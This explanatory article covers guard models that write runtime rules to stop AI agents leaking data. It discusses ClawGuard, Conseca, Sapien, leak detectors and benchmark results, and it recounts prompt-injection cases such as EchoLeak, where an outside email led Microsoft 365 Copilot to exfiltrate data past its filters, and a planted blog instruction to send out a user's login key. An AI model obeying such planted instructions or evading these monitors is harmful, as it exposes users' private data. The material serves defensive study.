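# How guard models write and change rules at runtime to stop data leaks

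## What a guard model does when it writes a rule

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database, a web fetcher or an email account. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and search internal files, which can give a program whose behaviour nobody can fully predict access to private data. A guard model is a second language model that watches what the agent reads, does and writes. In its simplest use, it allows or refuses single actions. A leak occurs when data reaches a person, system or place that had no permission to receive it. After detecting a leak, the guard model can also write a rule for every later action of the same kind. The rule might remove order numbers from replies, stop the agent reading a certain web page, or block a certain address.

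### The agent and the enforcement point

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model, a memory, a set of tools and the outside environment that the tools reach. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes how these parts work in a loop. The model selects an action, software executes it, and the model reads the result and uses it to select the next action. Outside text therefore keeps entering the agent as long as it works. A source is anything the agent reads, whether a document, a web page, a sender, a database, a memory entry or a tool. A destination is anywhere data can go, whether a reply, an email address, a web host, a file or another agent.

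The enforcement point is ordinary software that sits between the agent and its tools and applies rules to each action before it takes effect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) places this layer entirely outside the agent and treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. This way, the protection does not depend on the agent recognising an attack or obeying a security instruction.

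A guard model in this path can decide each action itself or supply rules and let software decide. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. It mentions ActGov, a system in which a language model proposes and refines the policies while a check outside the agent's reasoning validates each tool call.

What a rule can block depends on where it is enforced. *guardscope* (2026) counts 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect, and a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. If a company checks web requests but not email, even a perfect rule against sending out customer records won't stop an agent from emailing them.

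### How data gets out

The most visible way for data to leak is through the agent's reply to a user. Data can also leak through tool arguments, such as a search query or the body of an email, because the recipient sees whatever the agent wrote there. A web address can carry data too, even if the page is harmless, because the host's operator can read the address in the request. Files, messages to other agents and stored memory leak data more slowly, since another agent or a later session may pass it on. Microsoft (2025) adds covert channels, where an outsider who can observe whether the agent called a tool learns one bit.

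*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how many leaks a check on final outputs alone would miss. The study ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work and looked for private fields that the task did not require. In systems of several cooperating agents, 27.2% of runs leaked through the final output, but 68.9% leaked through at least one of the final output, the messages between agents and the shared memory. The paper reports that output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations. That figure appears to be the difference between the two percentages, so as a share of the leaking runs it is closer to 60%. The result calls for some caution because the study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and counted needless sharing between agents of the same system as a leak. In one example, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation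 that leaked nothing, but it had already sent another agent the patient's complete medical record.

Nobody attacked that scheduling agent, but many other leaks begin with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads and the agent follows them. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to put text in front of it, such as a web page, a shared document, an email or the data a tool returns. A language model receives the user's request and the outside text as one stream and has no reliable way to tell instructions from content. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that filtering out everything that resembles an instruction would not work, because agents legitimately take instructions from outside text, for example when they learn how to use a tool from its documentation.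 Harmful instructions differ from useful ones in where they came from and how far they change the task, and current agents keep poor track of where instructions came from.

### A leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and reported it privately in January 2025. Copilot answers questions by retrieving anything the user has permission to open. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, this included the mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. The researchers showed that an email from a stranger could make Copilot put some of this material in a web address inside its answer, and that the user's own application then contacted that address without a click. Copilot already had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of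 approved hosts. Reddy and Gujral (2025) conclude in *EchoLeak* that the demonstration got past all three.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June that rated the flaw critical. SecurityWeek reported that customers did not need to do anything. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip embedded images and one style of link from incoming external content, and they mention reports of new options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts.

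In a different case, an outside researcher reported a leak through images. Microsoft blocked that route outright, then blocked related routes, such as certain untrusted links. A fix like this is a rule in the sense used here, except that people wrote it. The fix for EchoLeak came about four months after the private report. A guard model that writes rules is meant to shorten that delay, but it requires trusting a model with work that engineers would otherwise do.

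Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about such cases, sees the same pattern in a dozen earlier products, which combined access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out.

### An invented shop

In this invented example, a support agent for an online shop meets all three conditions. It has access to an order database, a web fetcher and email. In 30 days it makes 12,000 outbound requests. In six of them, the agent sends order numbers to a host nobody at the shop recognises, each time after visiting the same supplier page. In another 180, it sends order numbers to the host of a courier that needs them to deliver parcels.

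One request in 2,000 is a leak. Among the 186 requests that carry order numbers outside the shop, legitimate ones outnumber leaks by 30 to 1, so an order number alone is weak evidence of a leak. The leaks and the legitimate requests go to entirely different destinations. The supplier page is probably the origin of the leaks, though six visits followed by six leaks do not yet prove it.

### One verdict, or a rule for every later action

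When a guard model gives a verdict, it allows or refuses one action and then judges the next one afresh. A rule is a stored condition and response that the enforcement point applies to every later action that matches. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system in which a language model proposes rules for agents, defines a rule as a pair $r = (\phi, d)$, where $\phi$ is a condition on the recorded properties of an action and $d$ is a decision to allow or refuse. The scope of the rule is the set of actions that satisfy $\phi$. In the paper's example, the condition is that the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation, and the decision is to refuse. A few observed actions may have prompted such a rule, but its scope also includes actions that nobody has seen yet.

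This is why a rule needs more care than a verdict. Suppose the shop's guard model mistakes one courier request for a leak. If it only refuses that request, the shop loses one request. If it writes the rule "send no order numbers to any outside host", the enforcement point stops all courier traffic, about six legitimate requests a day, until someone finds and removes the rule. Each of these lost requests is a false block, a legitimate action that a rule stops or damages. False blocks produce complaints, but a rule that wrongly approves a destination may last longer because it produces no sign of trouble.

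Even careful systems can introduce errors when they update their rules. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed recorded agent actions from three safety benchmarks, their system's rule updates turned 3.8% of previously correct decisions into wrong ones. Two systems that store lessons as written notes for a model to interpret did worse, at 7.5% and 8.5%.

### Why not fixed rules, or a model that judges everything

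Nobody knows all the requirements in advance, so an operator can't avoid generated rules by writing a good set beforehand. The shop could not have listed the unknown host before the first request to it. It could have prevented this leak by approving the courier and refusing every other host, but then the agent could no longer open a new supplier's site without someone editing the list.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) makes the stronger claim that rules cannot catch some harmful actions, however many an operator writes. The same command can send routine measurements to a monitoring service or stolen credentials to an attacker, and when the text is identical, no rule about the text can tell the two actions apart. Yang wrote an additional pack of rules for cloud systems and tested it on actions held back from development. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it stayed at 29% on database actions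 and 50% on software packages. Language models acting as judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2% overall on the same collection. The collection is curated and the work is by one independent researcher, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the argument does not depend on them.

That argument counts equally against rules written by a guard model and rules written by people. Yang accepts this and has the judge write rules only for threats with a fixed signature. In a replayed stream of traffic, the share of actions that still needed the judge fell only modestly, from 50% to 44%. Nguyen and colleagues report much wider coverage. Their system started with no rules and came to decide 80% to 89% of new actions by rule, depending on the benchmark. The test sets differ, so the two results are not directly comparable. Part of the gap probably comes from what the rules can refer to. Rules in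 *VEPA* test properties such as the recipient's affiliation and the sensitivity of the data. A small language model often has to infer these from raw text, so some of the uncertainty moves from deciding on the action to interpreting it. The invented shop is an easier case because software can read the host straight from the request. But a rule about hosts would have let the order numbers through if they had gone to an attacker's account on the courier's own host.

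The other way to avoid generated rules is to ask a model about every action, which is slower and less repeatable. Nguyen and colleagues checked a rule with three conditions in about 0.25 milliseconds, which they call negligible compared with a call to a language model. A model can also give different answers to the same question, while a rule gives the same decision whenever the recorded properties are the same. Christodorescu and colleagues add that if a monitor is right 99% of the time, an attacker can still search for the other 1%.

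False alarms are a more common problem. In an earlier version of Yang's system, a judge reviewed every action that the rules had not already blocked, and the false-positive rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. If those rates held for the invented shop, false alarms would rise from roughly 280 to 1,080 per 30 days, in order to catch six leaks. A later version let the judge step in only when it was confident. On a separate set of 630 actions, misses fell from 6.1% to 0.9% and false positives stayed at 2.1%.

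So the realistic choice is to use rules for what software can check and a model for the rest. Rules give repeatable decisions, but those decisions can still be wrong. On one benchmark, the rules of Nguyen and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 would mean no wrong refusals or permissions. That was 0.09 higher than the best alternative, but there were still many errors.

### When rules get written

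A guard model can write rules before the task starts, using only the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. It can also write them during the task, when the work changes direction or something suspicious appears. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on a software issue and then to summarise it. The agent's permissions should change from writing to reading, but by then its working text contains material that strangers may have written. Deleting that text is safe but discards useful work.

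The guard model can also write rules after an incident. In the invented shop, it can tell from the first request to the unknown host only that the destination is strange. It needs several requests to see that the same supplier page came before each one. Waiting gives it better evidence, but by then data has already leaked.

The full sequence, from the first limits to the later review, runs as follows:

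1. The operator sets standing rules, which no generated rule may override, and the guard model may add limits for the task.
2. The guard model detects a possible leak, confirms it and traces its source.
3. It chooses a response: redaction, which removes or replaces the sensitive parts of a text and lets the rest through, or a block on a source or destination.
4. It writes the rule.
5. Software checks whether the rule permits anything that was forbidden before, and if so, a person must approve it.
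6. The operator tests the rule on recorded actions and then on live traffic without enforcing it.
7. The enforcement point applies the rule, and the operator withdraws it if it causes harm or is no longer needed.
8. An auditor reviews the rules that have accumulated.

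## Limits set before the agent reads outside data

An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can influence only a model that reads the page. If a guard model writes its rules from the user's request before the agent opens anything, the planted text cannot affect them. The agent may still obey the text, but the enforcement point will check whatever the agent then tries against those rules. The start of a task is therefore the safest time to generate rules, although it is also when the guard model knows least about what the task will involve.

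### What the rule writer reads

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, an early system of this kind. Before each task, a language model receives the request, the tool documentation and any other information the developer has declared trustworthy, such as the user's name and known email addresses. The model writes a constraint for each tool, with a reason in plain language, and ordinary software then checks every action against these constraints. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model allowed the agent to send mail only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It did not allow the agent to delete mail.

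The agent completed an average of 14.0 of 20 invented office tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. The researchers also planted an email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A fixed policy against all changes also stopped the attack, but the agent completed no tasks under it. This was a small test with one planted email, so it mainly shows that the idea can work.

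*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system from a team that includes both Conseca authors, gives two reasons why using a second language model to restrain the first isn't circular. The rule writer never sees the attacker's text, and it translates the request into rules in a single step, so it has no long series of steps over which to drift off course. The argument assumes that the request really comes from the user and that the tool documentation is accurate.

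Either assumption can fail. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) considers an attacker who controls the task given to the agent. This would be easy in the invented shop, where any customer who opens a chat is the "user". A guard model that trusts the request would write permissive rules for anyone who asked for them. The paper's remedy is to let rules for a particular agent tighten the owner's policy but never loosen it. Tool documentation can also be hostile if a stranger supplies the tool, since the agent reads the description before it calls anything. The shop would therefore need to vet the descriptions of outside tools before letting a guard model draft rules from them.

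Another objection applies even if the rule writer sees only honest text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent could work out what Conseca is likely to permit, then combine harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence. In the invented shop, the agent could look up an order, then open a supplier's page with the order number in the web address. Both actions look ordinary, and Conseca checks each action without regard to earlier ones, so it would miss the leak unless the rules also limited what the address could contain.

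*ActPlane* (2026) tested limits on files, commands and network access that a generator wrote from the task description alone. Software enforced these limits at the operating-system level. The unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. The limits stopped the unsafe action in 78 of them, and in the other 28 the agent completed it without triggering a rule.

### How ClawGuard builds its rules

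*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for OpenClaw, an open framework for running agents. The system combines an operator's rules with rules for the task and asks the user to confirm the task rules.

The operator first sets base rules, which apply to every task. The published defaults deny access to stored passwords and keys, private network addresses, link shorteners and sites where anyone can post text. Some riskier actions, such as installing software or contacting an unlisted host, require approval.

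ClawGuard then asks the agent's underlying model to draft the task rules while the conversation contains only the system prompt and the user's request. The draft lists which hosts, file paths and commands the agent may use and which it may not. ClawGuard instructs the model to leave out any permission the task doesn't require, and to prefer asking the user when the need is unclear. The user reviews the draft and can change the task rules but not the base rules.

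During the task, the enforcement point extracts the host, path or command from each action and looks it up. A match on a forbidden list means deny, even if an allowed list matches as well. A match on an allowed list alone means allow, and no match at all means ask. Many actions have several parts, in which case the strictest verdict wins. With the verdicts ordered allow < ask < deny, the verdict on an action $a$ with parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

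$$V(a) = \max_i V(x_i).$$

ClawGuard blocks a command that reads a forbidden file, even if the command connects to an allowed host. It also refers commands that look disguised, such as those with partly encoded text, to the user. If the user doesn't answer within a time limit, ClawGuard blocks the action. It also redacts recognisable secrets, such as access keys, from what the agent sends to tools and receives from them.

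Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for a summary of three blog posts at a pastebin.com address, saved to a reports folder. The task rules allow that address, that folder and the tools for fetching, reading and writing, but forbid system commands. The third post contains planted instructions to send the user's private login key to an outside host and then delete the folder that holds it. The agent obeys and proposes a system command to do this. ClawGuard denies the command under two independent rules, the task rule against system commands and the base rule against accessing the key folder. The agent then saves the summary without interrupting the user.

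The default base rules in the paper's appendix forbid pastebin.com, because attackers use such sites to collect stolen data. A task rule can't override this ban, so with the published defaults ClawGuard would have blocked the first fetch in this example. This is probably an oversight, and an operator could fix it by editing the list. But many sites are both useful sources and convenient destinations for stolen data, and a rule that allows or blocks an entire host can't permit one use and prevent the other.

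### How well ClawGuard worked

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on six collections of attacks with 1,734 scenarios in total. The test setup refused by default any action for which ClawGuard would have asked a person for approval. GPT-5.4 judged from the record of each run whether the attack had succeeded. The defence rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack was prevented.

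The gains came mainly on three benchmarks that hide attacks in the agent's own skills and tools. SkillInject puts them in skill files, which are reusable instructions that extend what an agent can do. MCPTox and MCPSecurityBench use tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services.

| Benchmark | No added defence, five-model average | ClawGuard, five-model average | ClawGuard, weakest model |
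|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SkillInject | 56.67% | 86.67% | 77.38% |
| MCPTox | 62.10% | 89.50% | 83.56% |
| MCPSecurityBench | 75.86% | 94.21% | 85.36% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest model in each row and gained the most. On SkillInject, its defence rate rose from 25.00% to 77.38%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 97.62% to 100%. Most SkillInject attacks that still succeeded changed how the agent did a legitimate task. For example, one skill file contained instructions to skip the agent's review of sustainable-energy websites and give them a high score, which rules about hosts, paths and commands can't detect.

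The other three benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ChatInject, plant instructions in ordinary content such as web pages and emails. According to the paper's text, all five models resisted 100% of these attacks with ClawGuard, but its results table lists 99.08% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 99.82% for Qwen3.5 on InjecAgent. The difference hardly matters, because the models already resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks without ClawGuard. For the same reason, the benchmarks closest to the blog example provide little evidence of how much the rules add.

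The larger gains cannot be attributed to the task rules alone, because ClawGuard also includes the base rules, the redaction of secrets and a skill inspector, which uses the agent's own underlying model to check each new skill file before its first use. Zhao and colleagues did not test the system with these parts removed one at a time. On SkillInject, the skill inspector could account for much of the improvement.

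Another test used suspicious skills from a public repository. On the skills that tried to send data out, ClawGuard raised the weakest model's defence rate from 41% to 67%, and the best result for any model was 94%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to weaker models, which also have to inspect the skills and draft the rules. An operator running a weak agent model could have a stronger, separate guard model draft the rules instead.

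To measure how the defence affected normal work, the researchers ran ordinary web, operating-system and programming tasks. The agents kept 87.4% of their original performance when every approval was refused, and 95.1% with up to three approvals per task. The 87.4% figure is the fairer comparison with the defence rates, because the attack tests also refused every approval. A person answering the requests might have let some attacks through. Performance fell most on web tasks, to 78.5% of the original with no approvals, because they involve more unfamiliar sites. Token use, which largely determines what a model costs to run, rose by an average of 5.0% across the tasks the agents completed.

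### What user confirmation adds

Confirming a list once is less work than approving each action. A person may also notice a host unrelated to the request, and Conseca's written reasons should make this easier to spot. However, Tsai and Bagdasarian left user approval optional and only hypothesised that people would tire of it less than of ordinary permission requests. The tests of ClawGuard did not involve people confirming rules either, so neither study measured how often a user would catch a bad draft.

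Users are probably better at noticing rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. If the draft rules omit a folder the task needs, the agent gets stuck and the user finds out, but allowing an unnecessary host doesn't interrupt the task, so nobody has a reason to check the rules again.

In the invented shop, it's unclear who should confirm the limits. A customer can't judge which hosts the shop should trust, and might be the attacker. The shop's agent makes about 400 outbound requests a day, so having staff review a new list for every conversation would delay replies. It would be more practical for staff to approve one set of limits for each common kind of request, such as a delivery question or a return.

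Tiffany and colleagues instead send refusals back to the agent with an explanation, so that it can try something else. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in realistic software, the agent resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On the shorter tasks of AgentDojo, only 31% of refused calls led to a later call that the rules allowed. Many of those refusals blocked the one action the task depended on, such as sending a particular email, and the agent had no other way to do it.

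### Translating written policies before deployment

Some limits don't depend on the individual request, so an operator can prepare them before deploying the agent. Many companies already have written policies on what staff may do with customer data, but these are hard to turn into conditions that software can check.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model to turn the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for access rules. Software first uses the tool descriptions to build a schema, which fixes the names and types the rules can use. The model then drafts the rules, and two critics check them. The first is ordinary software that looks for syntax errors, invented names, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The second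 is a model that compares the rules with the original text. Their objections go back to the drafting model, which revises the rules.

The second critic matters because the software critic can't check whether a rule matches the meaning of the policy document. Suppose the invented shop's policy allows order numbers to go only to delivery partners, but the draft rule allows them to go to any business partner. The rule could still be valid Cedar, so only the second critic, or a person reading the result, could notice the mistake.

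Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written the policy with a language model's help and had coded 23 of its rules by hand. The team replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for such agents, and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. Even with the hand-coded protections in place, the Cedar rules blocked 42 of 49 adversarial runs. In the other seven, the agent had not tried to change any record.

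Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence of wider coverage, but the results on ordinary tasks cast some doubt on that reading. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on the setup. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before writing anything. A live agent might have complied after a refusal, but these runs were recorded, so the agent couldn't respond. The test therefore doesn't show how many of the blocks were false or whether an agent could still do its job. The team measured coverage but not usefulness, though they warn that developers may switch off protections that are too strict.

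The team used another model to transcribe extra constraints from the earlier researchers' code, so not all the tested rules came from the policy text. The test mostly concerned unauthorised changes to records, so it is only indirect evidence about leaks. The same pipeline would process a rule against sending records to an outside host, but nobody measured how well.

### Looking for leaks in the agent's code

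*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from the agent's code, which shows where data can actually go, rather than from a policy document. The pipeline maps the application's agents, the tools and memory each can use, and the messages they exchange. A language model then labels the sensitive data and traces possible paths from it to a reply, a tool or an outside service. The pipeline ranks these paths by risk and patches the worst ones. A patch might rewrite a prompt, remove a tool that an agent doesn't need, restrict the hosts a tool can contact or strip private fields from a request. The pipeline also produces runtime rules, for example that text from an untrusted source may not reach the arguments of a tool that sends data out.

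It then attacks the patched application and runs ordinary tasks to see whether anything has broken. It uses the results to patch the application again, for up to ten rounds. In each round, a model makes four attempts at each class of attack, adapting them to what failed before.

The researchers tested this on a network monitor, a personnel assistant, a trip planner, an email responder and a hiring system, three of which they had built themselves. The strongest attacks used urgency or safety pressure, which the paper calls stress. Before hardening, these succeeded in 26.7% to 58.4% of attempts. After hardening, the success rate of every class of attack fell to 0% in four of the five applications. In the network monitor, stress attacks still succeeded 7.4% of the time.

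The success rate of stress attacks against the network monitor fell from 58.4% to 7.4%, a large reduction of 87%. The paper's headline is a 91% reduction in leaks under stress, but that figure comes from adding up the success rates of all four attack classes, which fell from 81.9% to 7.4%. The zeros for the other three classes deserve some caution, because the pipeline keeps patching until its own attacks stop working, and the reported results appear to come from the same kind of attack. An attacker with a different method might do better.

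AgentDojo provides a more independent check, and the gain in security there was much smaller. The hardened agent resisted 74.1% of attacks, against 66.7% for the benchmark's default defence. On tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat service, it resisted 80%, against 100% for the default. However, it completed 72.2% of its tasks under attack, compared with 37.0% for the default. Shukla and colleagues explain that the default defence tends to refuse whenever it sees suspicious content, while theirs keeps working and lets a few more attacks through.

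Hardening also particularly affected one of the five applications, the personnel assistant, whose success on ordinary requests fell from 100% to 76.9%. Its agents work in sequence, so a restriction on an early step can disrupt all the later ones. When the researchers removed the analysis stage and patched indiscriminately, success fell further, to 64.2%. Knowing where the risky paths are therefore helps prevent false blocks as well as leaks.

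### When the request doesn't say enough

Many requests don't reveal which sources and destinations the task will need. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Before anyone opens the email, a rule writer can either allow almost everything or forbid actions that turn out to be necessary. Even a detailed request can mislead the rule writer. In one test of *Sapien*, the user wrote "London Luxury Hotel" but the database listed "London Luxury", so a rule that required the exact name blocked a legitimate action.

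Tiffany and colleagues deal with the first problem by leaving some of the rules to be written later. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a certain page, the initial rules allow it only to fetch that page. The rule writer then reads the page and adds rules for the listed tasks. This exposes the rule writer to outside text, but only to text whose instructions the user has asked the agent to follow. An attacker who can edit the page can still influence the new rules. Progent, another system, goes further and lets a model revise the rules in response to tool results in general.

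Waiting to write rules until the agent has read outside data can make them both tighter and more useful. In one task, a user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. A simpler system, which chose the permitted tools at the start, banned sending email because the user hadn't mentioned it. The task failed because the to-do list included sending a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the list, then allowed a reply to the sender and nobody else.

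To compare Sapien with the list of tools, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the rules still allowed any route to the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for the list of tools. On the full set of Toolathlon attacks, which abuse tools the task needs, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the list 32.4%. These percentages aren't comparable with ClawGuard's, because the agent in ClawGuard's tests could still refuse an attack, which made those tests less harsh.

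Most of the attacks that remained possible worked through the content of a message or file. On AgentDojo, another 16% were possible because the rules did not restrict reading, so the agent could open pages nobody had anticipated. This is a serious gap for preventing leaks, because the address of a page can carry private data out.

The extra precision also takes time. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on Toolathlon, writing the rules took an average of 148 seconds per task, versus 28 seconds for the list of tools. The whole task took 679 seconds, compared with 548 without rules. That may be acceptable for long office work. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the rules took 43 to 100 seconds, which is a long time for a customer waiting in a chat.

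In the invented shop, a customer who asks "where is my parcel?" doesn't name the courier, but the shop knows which courier it uses and can approve the courier's host in its standing rules. The supplier page is harder to approve in advance, since the agent may have a good reason to visit a page that nobody has listed. If unlisted hosts require approval, the enforcement point would hold the first request to the unknown host before any order number left the shop. A member of staff would see an unfamiliar address and an order number, but would not yet have proof that the supplier page was involved.

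## Confirming a leak and tracing its source

If a request would send an order number to an unfamiliar host, that is enough reason to hold it, but a rule affects every later request that matches it. Before writing a rule, the guard model needs to confirm that protected data was sent, where it went, and that the recipient had no permission to receive it. It also needs to identify the source that led the agent to send the data. A mistake about permission blocks a legitimate partner, while a mistake about the source blocks a harmless page and lets the actual source keep causing leaks.

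### Data, destination and permission

The log of outbound requests is better evidence of what data left than the agent's messages to the user. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had a small agent summarise web pages that had instructions hidden in their metadata. The agent sent secrets out in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of these leaks. The log should also record redirects, because the host named in a request may pass the data to another host.

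You can't tell from a request alone whether its recipient had permission. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that registers each sensitive record's owner, category and permitted recipients before the agent starts work. The owner can enter these details by hand, or software can infer them from contacts and existing access lists. In the invented shop, the entry for order numbers would list the customer, the staff and the courier, which would separate the 180 courier requests from the six leaks.

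A missing entry doesn't prove that a recipient lacked permission. The shop might have hired a second courier last week and forgotten to register it. If a recipient is merely unlisted, someone responsible for the data should confirm that it had no permission.

### What each detector catches and misses

Pattern matching searches outgoing text for strings of a known form, such as an order number or an access key. It takes very little compute, and a reviewer can check the match by eye. It misses data that the agent has encoded, paraphrased or split up. When Lan and colleagues spread a secret over several requests, their measure of leakage in a single request fell by 73%, and simple filters no longer caught the leak. Pattern matching also doesn't distinguish permitted use from a leak, so in the invented shop it would flag all 186 requests that carry order numbers.

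Planted markers avoid most of these false alarms. The operator adds fake records to the real ones and watches for them in outgoing data. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists the classic types as fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. No legitimate task needs a fake record, so finding one in outgoing data is strong evidence of a leak. But this method detects a leak only if the leaked data includes a marker. For example, a fake order might expose someone copying the invented shop's whole database, but it would never appear if each leak contained only the order number from the current conversation.

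Labels don't depend on the form of the data. Software attaches them when the agent reads something and carries them along as the agent works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system in which a label can list a document's authorised readers. When the agent combines items $x$ and $y$, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

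$$R(x \sqcup y) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

The label stays attached however the data is reworded, so it can expose a paraphrased or encoded leak. But nobody can reliably tell which inputs a language model used, so the software has to assume that every output depends on all of them. Suppose the invented shop's agent reads a customer's order and then a purchase price that only staff may see. Everything it writes afterwards is labelled "staff only", even a delivery date for the customer. Christodorescu and colleagues call this "label explosion", because eventually all data carries every label and the labels can't be used to tell restricted data from the rest.

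FIDES reduces the problem by storing some tool results in variables, which the agent can pass on without reading. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes graded labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. With either method, the operator has to connect the labelling software to every tool and memory store, because data can't be traced past a point where its label is lost.

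Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, measured how much labels miss without any comparison of content. They wrote 400 test scenarios, and in half of them outside data reached or influenced a sensitive action. A baseline modelled on FIDES, which treated a path from the data to the action as strong evidence, raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 cases. NeuroTaint, which also compares the text at both ends, raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 cases. The team built both NeuroTaint and the test, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. A plausible reason for the gap is that an agent often reads a page and then writes a report without including anything sensitive from the page.

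A language model acting as judge can use context that the other detectors ignore. With AlignmentCheck, a published prompt, the model judges whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It reads the user's request and the agent's tool calls but not the outside text, so planted instructions can't reach it directly. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. With an open Llama model as judge, it rated a hijacked run as more suspicious than a clean one 93% of the time. Detectors trained on a different benchmark did so 47% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

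This flexibility requires a model call for each action, and the judge's verdict doesn't prove that data moved. Judges seem more useful for reviewing cases that another method has already found. Cai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 203 data flows that NeuroTaint had flagged, and the model rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real cases. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, also rejected all the false alarms but kept only 126 of the real cases.

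### The credential-leak study

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested three less common detectors on agents that hold passwords and access keys in the same context as untrusted content.

The first is a probe that reads the agent's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An agent about to reveal a password may encode it so that pattern matching misses it, but its activations may already differ from those in ordinary work. The probe takes readings from the last quarter of the model's layers, at positions after both the credential and the request. The model processes text from left to right, so activations at the credential itself can't reflect a request that comes later. A small neural network then compares the readings with a baseline from 500 clean prompts and judges whether the agent is about to leak the credential before it writes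 anything.

On held-out prompts for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe ranked an attack above a clean prompt 99.8% of the time, compared with 73% for an exact-string search. The probe's false-positive rate was 1.5%. The researchers warn against expecting such results in deployment, because they knew where the credentials were and chose the reading positions accordingly. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model through an online service usually lack.

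For the second detector, the researchers generated fake credentials that imitate the character sequences of real ones, so an attacker can't filter them out by their form. They also calibrated the alarm threshold on clean outputs instead of setting it by hand. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, for example, the operator picks a threshold that about 99% of the clean outputs stay below. This calibration works only while later clean outputs resemble the ones used for it.

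If an attacker sees $m$ real and $k$ fake credentials and takes one at random, the chance of detection is

$$P = \frac{k}{m+k}(1-\beta),$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that the detector misses a leaked marker. With three real credentials, nine fake ones and a 1% miss rate, this comes to 74%. It drops towards zero if something in the text reveals which credential works.

Chauhan and Revankar compared combinations of these methods on attacks that took a single turn, with 1,000 clean prompts to measure false alarms.

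| Setup | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | Added delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search for planted credentials | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Input filter | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Full system without the activation probe | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Activation probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The third detector looks for secrets that an agent releases in pieces, perhaps one character per turn. After each turn, a trained model estimates how many bits of information the output reveals about the secret, and the system adds that estimate to a running total. The system removes suspicious text when the total nears a set budget and blocks the output when the total reaches it. A single turn can add at most about 4.1 bits, so with the tested budget of 10 bits, the total can't trigger a block before the third turn. The estimate can be lower than the amount actually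 leaked.

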